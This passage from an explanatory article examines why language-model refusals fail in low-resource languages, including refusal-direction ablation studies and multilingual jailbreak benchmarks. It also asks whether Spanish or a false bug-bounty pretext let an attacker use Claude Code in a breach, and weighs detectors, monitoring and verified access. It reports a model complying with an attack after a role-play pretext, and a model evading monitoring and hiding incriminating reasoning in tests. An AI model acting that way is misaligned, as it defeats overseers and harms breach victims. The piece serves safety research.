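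The 12-language version also used 12 times as many examples, so the comparison changed more than the language mix. Both models had already had safety training before anyone altered them, so the English examples may have revived protections that the models had learned earlier in other languages.

In a further test, the researchers retrained the smaller model on one language at a time. English examples gave the best protection across all languages, while Latvian and Lithuanian examples gave the worst. This may be because a model learns less from safety examples in a language it handles poorly. If so, translating the safety data into every language would help less than one would expect from the dataset counts.

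### How researchers find the refusal direction

Each layer of a model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number and measure whether harmful and harmless prompts end up in different places.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that in many models one direction in this space largely controls refusal. To find it, they gave a model a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, recorded the activations at a particular layer and token position, and averaged each set. They then subtracted one average from the other:

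Refusal direction = average activation for harmful prompts − average activation for harmless prompts

Averaging cancels most of what is particular to each prompt, such as its topic or length, and leaves what the harmful prompts have in common. The result differs slightly by layer and position, so the researchers tried many candidates and kept one that worked well when they intervened on the model.

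Removing the direction means subtracting each activation's component along it, at every layer. Adding it means pushing the activations further along it, which only has to be done at one layer. Across 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

An attacker cannot do this through a chat window, because it requires access to the model's internals. It still helps explain jailbreaks because the evidence is causal. Arditi and colleagues changed one thing inside the model, and its refusals changed as a result. But they caution that it is unclear what the direction represents, and that the finding may not hold for proprietary models.

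### Does the direction work in other languages?

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and repeated the experiment. Removing the English direction sharply increased the share of harmful requests that the models answered in every language, though it should have affected only English if refusal worked separately in each language. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B already answered 57% of harmful requests, the rate rose to 87%.

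Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked nearly as well. Removing any one of them raised the share of harmful requests answered to around 90% or more in most languages. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's rate to zero in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba.

These results make it unlikely that models simply lack a refusal mechanism in other languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is shared, but that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English but between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. Harmful prompts that got answers lay between the two groups.

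Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation. Its silhouette score for Llama was 0.32, better than German's 0.22, yet Llama answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to its harmful prompts being grouped closely together, even though they are poorly separated from the harmless ones. That may be right, but it means the silhouette score doesn't reliably predict whether a model will refuse.

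Yoruba was also the only language in the study with very weak refusals. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated the work with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Language | No intervention | English direction removed | English direction added |
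|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

The English direction worked as well in Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, as it had in the languages Wang and colleagues tested. Adding it in Bashkir and Tajik more than halved the share of harmful requests the model answered, but the model still answered about two in five. Removing it in these two languages was less informative, since the model was already answering nearly everything.

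Ivanova also calculated directions from each of the new languages. The Belarusian direction transferred well to English, but removing the Bashkir one barely changed the model's answers in English. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak refusals do not reliably affect refusal in any language. This is too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised the share of harmful requests answered from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian.

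The choice of layer may explain some of the failures. Ivanova used activations from layer 30, but the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so around layers 20 to 25. Translation is another possible cause, particularly for Bashkir, where Ivanova had the least confidence in the manual checks.

### Two ways to miss a harmful request

The *Minionese* study examined the activations of its three small models to find out where refusals fail. Ifebi and colleagues distinguish two failures. In one, the model represents the request as harmful, but this doesn't trigger a refusal. In the other, the model barely represents the harm.

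The distinction between recognising harm and refusing builds on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), which compared activations at two points in a prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, prompts clustered by whether they were harmful. At the end of the standard markers that follow the instruction, they clustered by whether the model then refused. The two therefore appear to be separate steps, and a model could recognise harm without refusing.

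Ifebi and colleagues treat refusal as a threshold, so the model refuses if a prompt's activation extends more than 0.95 along the refusal direction. A simplified example with two dimensions instead of thousands shows how this can fail. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and each activation contains only the model's representation of harm. The strength of the refusal signal is the dot product of the activation and the refusal direction, which here is the activation's first number.

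A harmful English prompt at (1.2, 0.3) has a refusal signal of 1.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.2, so the model refuses. The same request in a low-resource language might be at (0.6, 1.1), where the signal is only 0.6, so the model answers.

| Harmful prompt | Activation | Length | Refusal signal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1.2, 0.3) | 1.24 | 1.2 | Refusal |
| Low-resource, harm represented | (0.6, 1.1) | 1.25 | 0.6 | Answer |
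| Low-resource, harm barely represented | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.2 | Answer |

The first two activations are almost equally long, so the model represents the harm about as strongly in both. But in the low-resource language, most of that representation points in a direction that has no effect on refusal. The third prompt shows the other failure, in which the model represents the harm only weakly in every direction.

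The example also shows why adding the refusal direction might work better in some languages than others. Adding 0.5 along it raises the second prompt's signal to 1.1, and the model now refuses. The third prompt reaches only 0.7, which is still too low. Adding 0.8 would raise it to 1.0, but it would also raise a harmless prompt in the same language from 0.18 to 0.98, and the model would refuse both. Only an addition between 0.75 and 0.77 would separate the two. If a model can hardly distinguish harmful from harmless requests, making it more likely to refuse mostly makes it refuse both.

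### What Minionese found in the activations

Ifebi and colleagues tested whether the models represented harm by training probes to tell harmful prompts from their harmless counterparts. They measured accuracy as the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. In the three language tiers with more training text, accuracy was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. These tiers include Swahili, in which two of the three models refused almost nothing. In Yoruba and Zulu, accuracy was close to 0.5 in the later layers.

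In Swahili, therefore, the models seem to recognise harm without refusing, while in Yoruba and Zulu it seems more likely that the representation of harm breaks down. But the probe results may overstate how much the models recognised. Since the twin prompts differ only in a few substituted phrases, a probe could separate them by detecting the change of subject, even if the model didn't represent either prompt as something to refuse.

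Ifebi and colleagues classified most failures as mixed, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weakened. A few were pure detection failures, all in the lowest tier. They found no case in which a strong harm signal reached the refusal mechanism and the model suppressed it. They conclude that the refusal mechanism stays intact under language-based jailbreaks but receives too little input.

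Their descriptions of these categories are inconsistent. They first define mixed failures as ones where both signals are weak, but later say that these failures involve a usable representation of harm. They also attribute failures in the lowest tier to poor detection, although they classify few of them that way. The two failures are probably better treated as ends of a range than as separate categories.

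The models also represented harm along different directions in different languages. In the high-resource languages, the direction was 40 to 65 degrees from the English one, depending on the model. In the lowest tier, it was 85 to 90 degrees away, so it had almost nothing in common with the English direction. This fits the geometric example, but the models still mostly refused in the high-resource languages despite a substantial angle. These angles also compare harm in two languages, while the outcome in the example depends on the angle between harm and the refusal direction.

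If recognising harm leads to refusal, languages with a stronger harm signal should generally have a stronger refusal signal. That was true for Qwen, with a correlation of 0.53, but the correlation was −0.79 for Aya and −0.68 for Llama. A weak correlation would fit the idea that recognising harm sometimes fails to trigger refusal, but a strong negative one suggests that the explanation is incomplete or that the measurements don't capture what they are meant to.

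### Which parts of the explanation are causal?

The evidence is strongest for the last step. Arditi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Ivanova all changed activations along a refusal direction and saw refusals change. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* intervened on both a harm signal and a refusal signal. In a task designed to tell the two apart, strengthening them had opposite effects on the reply, which is good evidence that they are distinct.

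The evidence that refusals fail in low-resource languages because models recognize harm poorly is correlational, as Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge about their own analysis. Languages with weak harm signals also tend to have less training text, fewer safety examples and worse machine translations, any of which could contribute to the failures.

Wang and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They calculated the average difference in activations between harmful prompts the model answered and those it refused. Adding this difference to refused prompts made the model answer 20–70% of them, and subtracting it from answered prompts restored nearly all the refusals. So the position of a prompt's activation affects whether the model refuses, but this does not show that changing the language moved it there. A better test would strengthen only the representation of harm in, say, Swahili prompts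 and check whether the model refuses the harmful ones again without refusing more harmless ones.

### Is one direction too simple?

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculates separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, ranging from declining harmful requests to saying that a question is too vague to answer. The directions differ considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

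Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how a model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for more information. Removing the safety direction eliminated most refusals of harmful requests but left roughly 30–50% of refusals made for other reasons, such as missing information. A single direction is therefore a reasonable approximation for refusals of harmful requests, the kind that matters for jailbreaks, but not for refusal in general.

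Ifebi and colleagues reached a compatible result by fitting up to five refusal directions to each model. Only the first direction separated harmful from harmless prompts well in languages other than English. The others had little effect there or made the separation worse. Even the first did almost nothing in the lowest tier or in Swahili.

Removing a direction may also work less evenly across languages than Wang and colleagues' results suggest. Krasnodębska and colleagues started from an altered 8-billion-parameter model that gave harmful answers to 79% of questions in Polish but only 26% in German. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues counted non-refusals, while Krasnodębska and colleagues counted harmful answers. Still, such a large gap between two well-resourced languages is hard to explain by scoring alone.

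### From open models to commercial systems

The basic finding about refusal directions holds for open models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the most detailed evidence on low-resource languages comes from models with 7 to 14 billion. The gap between languages may shrink as models grow. In the study by Krasnodębska and colleagues, the smaller of two unaltered Llama models gave harmful answers 2.0% of the time in high-resource languages and 18.5% of the time in lower-resource ones. For the larger model, the rates were 1.6% and 4.4%. But this is only one pair of models, and none of the languages was as poorly resourced as Yoruba.

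Proprietary models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra may well have a shared refusal direction with the same weakness, but only their developers can check, because outsiders can't examine the models' activations.

Commercial systems often have classifiers as well, so a failed refusal doesn't always mean that the user gets an answer. But a classifier has its own training data, so it cannot benefit from what the main model has learned about refusing in Swahili. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* that detectors trained mostly on dominant languages come to depend on how attacks are worded in those languages rather than on what the attacker wants. A classifier trained on English jailbreaks might learn to react to certain English phrases. It could then miss a translated jailbreak, which doesn't contain those phrases, even if it can process the new language.

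A classifier can also catch a request that the model fails to refuse. Using both helps most when they fail on different prompts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model fails to refuse 2% of harmful requests in English and the classifier misses 5% of those, so 0.1% get through. If the rates in a low-resource language are 50% and 40%, then 20% get through, which is 200 times as many. The classifier still blocks more than half of the requests that the model fails to refuse, but both are weak in the same language because both learned mainly from English.

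Little direct evidence exists on how well commercial systems' classifiers perform in different languages. Tests of open classifiers do not show a simple decline as training text becomes scarcer. When Krasnodębska and colleagues had three models label the same questions as safe or unsafe, the labels matched more than 90% of the time, and agreement was more stable in some less-represented languages, including Lithuanian and Latvian. But this agreement does not show that the labels were accurate, since classifiers with similar training can make the same mistakes. Two of the three models also disagreed often enough that the researchers kept only the questions both had labelled unsafe.

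Classifiers that screen answers should have less trouble with a change of language when the answer is attack code, because usually only a script's comments and variable names depend on the language of the request.

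## Was Spanish the reason the safeguards gave way, and is attack code refused less in other languages?

Spanish explains the Mexican breach only if Claude would have refused the same requests in English, which the published accounts don't test. VPN Central credits Spanish on the basis of an unconfirmed quotation, while Oasis Security credits the role-play and mentions Spanish only as the language of the prompts and logs.

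### Spanish before and after the refusal

The attacker was already writing in Spanish when Claude objected, and neither Oasis nor Claims Journal's copy of the Bloomberg report mentions a switch of language before Claude complied. If the language stayed the same, something else must explain why Claude complied.

Even if Spanish doesn't explain why Claude refused at one point and complied at another, it might have weakened Claude's refusals just enough for the attacker's playbook to work. The order of events can't rule this out.

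Claude's objection to deleting logs has circulated in English, and Claims Journal doesn't say whether that is a translation. The original was probably in Spanish, since Oasis describes the logs it found as Spanish-language and chatbots normally reply in the user's language. Even if Claude replied in English, it recognised the problem in a Spanish conversation.

The use of Spanish is also poor evidence of a tactic, because a Spanish speaker would have had an ordinary reason to write in Spanish, especially when working through Mexican government records. It would be more suspicious if the attacker had tried English, been refused and then repeated the request in Spanish, but none of these accounts describes that.

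### The same requests in English and Spanish

Ifebi and colleagues put Spanish and four other languages in the best-protected tier of their *Minionese* benchmark. In this tier, the Llama model failed to refuse only about 8% of plainly translated harmful prompts on average. That average is low, but the rate in Spanish alone could have been as high as 40% if Llama had refused every such prompt in the other four languages.

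Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *LLMs Lost in Translation*. They translated about 15,000 English prompts into Spanish, French, German and Italian with three translation systems, and kept the version that scored best on an automated quality measure. A separate model, LlamaGuard-3, then classified each reply as safe or unsafe. Cybercrime is one of their 32 categories, and the published percentages for it are consistent with 457 prompts per language, or about 3% of the total.

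The table shows how often ten models gave unsafe answers to those cybercrime prompts.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| Aya 23 8B | 39.4% | 53.4% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Command R 32B | 6.1% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 0.2% |
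| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.0% |

This is the best available evidence for the claim about Spanish. Six of the ten models did worse in Spanish, two of them by a wide margin (14 percentage points for Aya 23 and about 9 for Command R). But both were also weak in English. The average rate across all ten models was about 2.5 points higher in Spanish, but only about a quarter of a point higher without those two.

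Spanish did not consistently lead to more unsafe answers. Llama 3 gave one unsafe answer in English and 12 in Spanish, while its successor, Llama 3.1, gave seven in English and none in Spanish, so testing only one of them would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. GPT-4o gave no more than one unsafe answer in any of the five languages. Some of the differences between languages amount to only a few replies.

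The effect of language also depended on the subject. Llama 3.1 answered 55% of propaganda prompts safely in English and 98% in Spanish, but for kidnapping the figures were 99% in English and 87% in Spanish. English is therefore not always the safest language, and a model's overall safety score in Spanish does not reliably predict how it handles hacking requests.

Friedrich and colleagues also checked whether a model's replies to the same prompt received the same safety verdict in English and Spanish. For GPT-4o, the verdicts matched for 97.5% of prompts across all categories. An attacker might therefore occasionally get in Spanish what the model had just refused in English, or the other way round, even if the average rates were equal. However, the researchers let the models vary their wording at random, so some verdicts might have differed even between two runs of the same English prompt.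 The match between two English runs would be a fairer baseline than the 100% they suggest one might expect.

These results are limited evidence about the Mexican breach. The ten models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include no version of Claude. The scores count safe answers, not refusals, so a harmless but useless reply improves a model's score. The researchers limited replies to 200 tokens, which would cut off a longer script. And a question about cybercrime may call for an explanation instead of code.

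### What the malicious-code benchmarks compare

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 public sets of prompts that test whether models refuse to write malicious code. Its descriptions of these sets mention no comparison between human languages, even though the field's largest set has 12,662 prompts. Such a comparison may exist elsewhere.

In these benchmarks, "language" usually means a programming language. *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 473 requests and reported that the models refused only 7.3% of the requests in a category called translation. Those requests asked a model to convert existing malicious code from one programming language into another, so the result doesn't show whether a request in Spanish works better than one in English.

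Studies have compared human languages using general harm benchmarks, some of which contain many coding requests. Young and Moody count 129 requests for executable code among the 520 prompts in AdvBench, or about 25%. In the 2023 study that found such weak refusals in Zulu, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated all 520, so about a quarter of their prompts asked for code. *Minionese* uses 385 AdvBench prompts, of which about 95 would ask for code if the proportion is the same.

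The published averages combine requests for attack code with requests on subjects such as fraud, weapons and disinformation. If a quarter of the requests were for code, and refusals fell by 40 percentage points for prose but not at all for code, the average would still fall by 30 points. Researchers who have kept the replies could calculate the refusal rate for code without running new tests. For *Minionese*, this would give a direct comparison between English and Spanish, although only for three small open models.

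*S-Eval* (2024) is the largest of the bilingual tests. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), a language model generated more than 220,000 prompts for it in English and Chinese. *S-Eval* covers harm in general, with crimes and illegal activities as one dimension, so its overall scores don't isolate hacking. It reports that models' safety scores varied more in English than in Chinese, with 95% intervals about 50 and 31 percentage points wide. These intervals measure how much the models differed from each other, so they don't show whether any model refused less in Chinese.

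### Why code could differ from prose

Results for prose may not carry over to code, even within English. Young and Moody report that in their own unpublished experiment, 13 coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but complied more often with matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. These figures are tentative because other researchers cannot yet examine the data. But if the gap is real, a model that refuses harmful prose equally well in English and Spanish could still treat code differently.

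Programming requests change less in translation than most other requests. Terms such as SQL and Python usually stay the same, as do function names, error messages and any code the user pastes in. This could help an attacker who writes in a language the model handles poorly. A model asked for a phishing email in Zulu has to understand the request and write convincing Zulu. A model asked for a script still has to understand the request, but the code runs the same way whatever language the attacker used, even if its comments are awkward.

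The same stability could also help safeguards. A model may have learned from its English safety training to associate certain technical terms with attacks, and many of those terms would also appear in a Spanish or Zulu prompt. Switching languages might therefore weaken its refusals less for code than for prose.

RMCBench offers some indirect support for this. The models refused 60.8% of requests containing explicit terms for malicious software or behaviour, but only 28.4% of those that described what the code should do without such terms. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the terms. However, the two groups contained different tasks, 80 in one and 102 in the other, so some tasks without such terms may have seemed less dangerous. Wording each task both with and without the terms would have been a cleaner test.

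Another result from RMCBench points the other way. When the request included malicious code for the model to complete or convert, the average refusal rate was only 11.5%. Code is the part of a request that changes least between human languages, but that helps a safeguard only if it treats malicious code as a warning, which the models of 2024 often failed to do.

In Spanish, all these effects are probably small, because models with plenty of Spanish training text should understand the request with or without familiar technical terms. They could matter much more in Zulu or Yoruba. It is unclear whether the gap for code in those languages is smaller or larger than the gap for prose.

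### Crossing language with pretext

Separating the effect of Spanish from the effect of the bug bounty story requires an experiment that varies both. Researchers would send the same model four versions of each malicious-code request, in English and Spanish, with and without the story. Each version would start in a new session so that an earlier refusal could not influence the next answer. Security professionals fluent in both languages would check that the requested code is the same in all four versions.

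Suppose, using invented rates, that the model complied as follows.

| | English | Spanish | Effect of Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Request with pretext | 40% | 43% | +3 points |
| Effect of pretext | +30 points | +31 points | |

An attacker who used Spanish and a pretext would succeed with 43 requests in 100. Without the pretext, 12 would still succeed, so 31 of the 43 (72%) depended on it. In English with the pretext, 40 would succeed, so only three of the 43 (7%) depended on Spanish. This calculation assumes that every request that succeeds without the pretext also succeeds with it, and every request that succeeds in English also succeeds in Spanish. The comparison by Friedrich and colleagues suggests the second assumption would not always hold, since some models gave more unsafe answers in English.

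At these rates, Spanish helped slightly, but saying that it defeated the safeguards would be misleading. If the English rate with a pretext were 15% instead of 40%, and the other three rates were unchanged, Spanish would still add only 2 points to the rate for a bare request, but it would add 28 points to the rate for one with a pretext. About 65% of the successes would then depend on Spanish, and the popular explanation of the breach would be largely right.

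Tests of bare requests can't distinguish between these two cases, because the rates are 10% and 12% in both. The small differences between English and Spanish in other studies therefore count against the claim, but it could still be true if Spanish made Claude much more likely to accept a false pretext.

The 2023 study by Deng and colleagues came close to this design. Changing the language raised GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers by an average of about 5 percentage points for plain requests, and by about 12 when the researchers added an English jailbreak prompt. So the effect of language can grow, at least in percentage points, when an attacker combines it with another technique. But the study tested harmful requests in general and did not include Spanish.

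A small language effect also takes many replies to detect. Researchers would need roughly 4,000 independent replies in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 43% at the usual 5% significance level. About 30 per group would be enough to detect the rise from 10% to 40%. Comparing the same requests in both languages can reduce the 4,000, but sending one request 100 times is less informative than sending 100 different requests, because the results would depend too heavily on that request.

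Errors in judging the replies could easily exceed 3 points. Young and Moody found that none of the 13 benchmarks reports a standard measure of agreement between the people or models labelling refusals. For MalwareBench, one of the 13, GPT-4o's judgements matched human experts' labels on only about 80% of 300 replies. A judge slightly more lenient towards replies in Spanish could make language appear to have an effect when it had none.

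Researchers can also check code by running it on an isolated test system. JAWS-Bench, another of the 13, does this for coding agents. When agents received only a written request, they accepted 61% of requests on average, but only 27% of requests resulted in code that ran from start to finish. An experiment on language should report both rates to show how often the safeguard failed and how often the attacker got working code.

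It should test agents as well as chatbots, since the Mexican attacker relied on Claude Code. Young and Moody report that, in the JAWS-Bench study, placing a model inside an agent multiplied the attack success rate by about 1.6. If agents respond to language or pretexts differently from chatbots, testing only chatbots could lead to the wrong conclusion about this breach.

Anthropic could also run the test on the attacker's own conversation. It could translate the conversation into English, up to the message that got past the safeguards, and send both the original and the translation many times to the version of Claude that the attacker used. If Claude complied at similar rates, Spanish would be a very unlikely explanation. A much lower rate in English would support that explanation. Anthropic could publish the two rates without releasing the prompts.

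## Which safeguards help, and what do they cost honest users?

If Spanish turned out to explain the Mexican breach, the obvious remedy would be to train Claude to refuse as reliably in Spanish as in English. That wouldn't help against a false bug bounty story, which an attacker can tell in any language. Each safeguard addresses a particular failure, and making one stricter usually stops more honest users too, especially those who work in security.

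### Safety training in more languages

Adding safety examples in other languages directly addresses mismatched generalisation, but when Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained two Llama models this way, it worked better for the larger one.

Jiang and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to defend models through safety training. Deng and colleagues made multilingual jailbreaks less effective by training models on safety examples that a language model had written in several languages. Li and colleagues substantially improved a model's defences without harming its original performance. But a model can keep its general abilities and still become less willing to help security professionals.

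More training may also do little in languages such as Yoruba, if the model barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Detecting jailbreaks in any language

Another approach, which doesn't change the model, is to put a separate detector in front of it. In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues published MLJailDe, a detector meant to recognise a jailbreak by its intent, regardless of the language.

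They started with 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and had a language model translate them into ten languages. They translated each version back into English to check its meaning, and kept a translated jailbreak only if it still produced a harmful answer. This gave them 3,471 training examples. During training, the detector learned to represent jailbreaks in different languages as similar to each other and unlike honest prompts.

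The test used 60 prompts in each of 11 languages, and half of them were again jailbreaks. The last column below is calculated from the published results.

| Training data | Jailbreaks caught | Honest prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Unchecked translations | 98.5% | 5.2% |
| Checked translations | 97.3% | 0.3% |

The detector trained only on English missed at least 88% of the jailbreaks in the other ten languages. This exaggerates the weakness of English-only training, because the same underlying model caught 47.3% of all the jailbreaks when the researchers trained it on English in a more conventional way. MLJailDe's method seems to need training data in several languages to work at all.

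Jiang and colleagues also tested the detector on languages left out of its training data, one at a time. It caught every jailbreak in Urdu and Javanese, 93–97% in seven other languages and 83% in Burmese, for an average of 95%. When they left out six languages at once, it still caught more than 94%.

These results are promising, but each language had only 30 jailbreaks, so one more miss would lower a score by more than 3 percentage points. Seven of the ten languages are South Asian, and Marathi may be fairly easy for a detector trained on Gujarati. Swahili is a better test because it was the only African language in the set, and the detector caught 29 of its 30 jailbreaks. The study did not include Spanish, Zulu or Yoruba.

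The main results come from the best of five training runs, in which the detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest prompts. The average across all five runs was about 2%.

General-purpose models recognised jailbreaks well across languages when the researchers asked them whether each prompt was safe. GPT-5 caught 99.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all of them. Both models made errors more often on honest prompts, with GPT-5 wrongly flagging about 9% and Claude about 17%.

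MLJailDe checks prompts one at a time for signs of a jailbreak, and a plainly worded lie about a penetration test may not show any. It could therefore stop much of the language-switching but do little about false pretexts or tasks that an attacker has split into innocent-looking parts.

### Classifiers and probes in commercial systems

AI companies say much more about which safeguards they use than about how well those safeguards work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published what share of real attacks its cyber classifiers catch, or those classifiers' error rates in different languages.

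OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for security professionals. Its Blue tier removes the classifiers and other system-level guardrails that screen cyber requests, and its Red tier offers models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine.

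| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the guardrails made almost no difference on this test because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused nearly everything. The test didn't measure the guardrails' main value, which is stopping requests after a jailbreak has defeated the model's own refusals. The guardrails may have a bigger effect on less advanced requests. OpenAI acknowledges that they can block legitimate defensive work.

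Probes can help where a model recognises a harmful request but answers it anyway. Based on the *Minionese* results, this could include requests in Swahili but probably not in Yoruba or Zulu. Anthropic's public statements don't give error rates for the probes in Claude Opus 4.6.

### Monitoring sessions and banning accounts

Monitoring a whole session helps when each step looks innocent and only the sequence reveals the attack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sessions, but gives no success rate.

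OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's external work with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. This monitoring checks whether the model oversteps its instructions, so it isn't designed to detect a user lying about having permission. It may also have less evidence to work with than before, because OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When told to evade monitoring in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded.

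OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This lets the company act on a suspicion without closing the account, which makes sense when the evidence is weak. But an honest researcher with a suspicious-looking history would get worse answers to legitimate questions.

Account bans come even later. They interrupt an attacker's work, as Google's account closures did, but they do little to stop attackers who can open or steal another account or switch to another company's model.

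### What a 1% error rate costs

Attacks are rare, so even an accurate filter can block more honest requests than malicious ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company receives a million requests, 1,000 of them malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests (950) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (9,990).

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
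| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 |
| Allowed | 50 | 989,010 |

Only about 9% of the blocked requests are malicious. Raising the catch rate to 99% would stop another 40 attacks but barely change that share. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of honest requests blocked to 999, so about half of the blocked requests would be attacks.

A test like the one for MLJailDe, with 330 honest prompts, is too small to distinguish a filter with a 1% error rate from one with a 0.1% error rate. The first would flag about three prompts on average, and the second would usually flag none.

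The average error rate also doesn't show which honest users are blocked most often. Suppose 20,000 of the honest requests are for security work, and these account for half of the filter's mistakes. The filter would then block 4,995 of them, or about 25%, but only 0.5% of the other honest requests. A company could accurately report a 1% error rate even though its product often failed security professionals.

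A company could send flagged requests to a slower, more careful check instead of blocking them immediately. If that check confirmed 90% of the malicious requests and cleared 90% of the honest ones, the system would stop 855 attacks and 999 honest requests. However, 95 more attacks would succeed than with the first filter alone.

### Replacing the claim with an identity check

Verified access is meant to reduce this burden for security professionals. The company checks a user's identity and work once, then loosens the safeguards on that account, instead of judging the user's claim to be authorised in every conversation.

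Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026. It now has three tiers, which cover models from Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 onwards.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
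| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details. Anthropic reviews applications for the most permissive tier with the US government. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may sometimes block work it has approved.

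People without verification can use the generally available Claude models to review their own code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. According to an October version of Anthropic's terms, classifiers may interrupt them if they analyse malware or check whether an exploit works.

The tiers fit salaried security teams better than independent testers. A bug bounty hunter applying alone can only get Defense Access, which does not allow exploit development. A testing firm needs separate approval to use the programme for clients, although testing clients' systems is its main business. Anthropic may also turn down organisations because they mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, or because of the legal environment they operate in, so better documents may not help honest testers in some countries.

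OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* terms for GPT-5.5 similarly limit use to systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. Customers can't pass their access on to others, and approval doesn't remove every refusal. OpenAI later divided access into Blue and Red.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the model's cyber use to defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocked it from creating exploits. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a more permissive model in November. kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* reports that this model is initially available only to some approved Red users. It completed 95% of the tasks in a test of writing exploits for known flaws, while Astra refused every task, even with Blue access.

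Suppose verified professionals send 60% of the security requests in the invented example. Exempting them from the filter would spare about 3,000 of the 4,995 requests it wrongly blocks. But the filter would also stop catching attacks sent from their accounts, which would give attackers more reason to steal those accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore tightening account security. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys, even for its lowest tier, from 15 December 2026.

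An identity check doesn't show that a client has agreed to a particular test. The companies largely rely on the user's promise, on monitoring, and on verified users being easier to trace. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only permitted targets. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that the model stayed within bounds in 99.93% of trials, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This training protects outsiders from the model's mistakes, but not from a user who lies about which targets are permitted.

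### How often do safeguards stop defenders?

*Defensive Refusal Bias* still has the best measurement of how often models wrongly refuse defenders' requests, roughly 12%, but it tested 2024 models and its automated count was too high.

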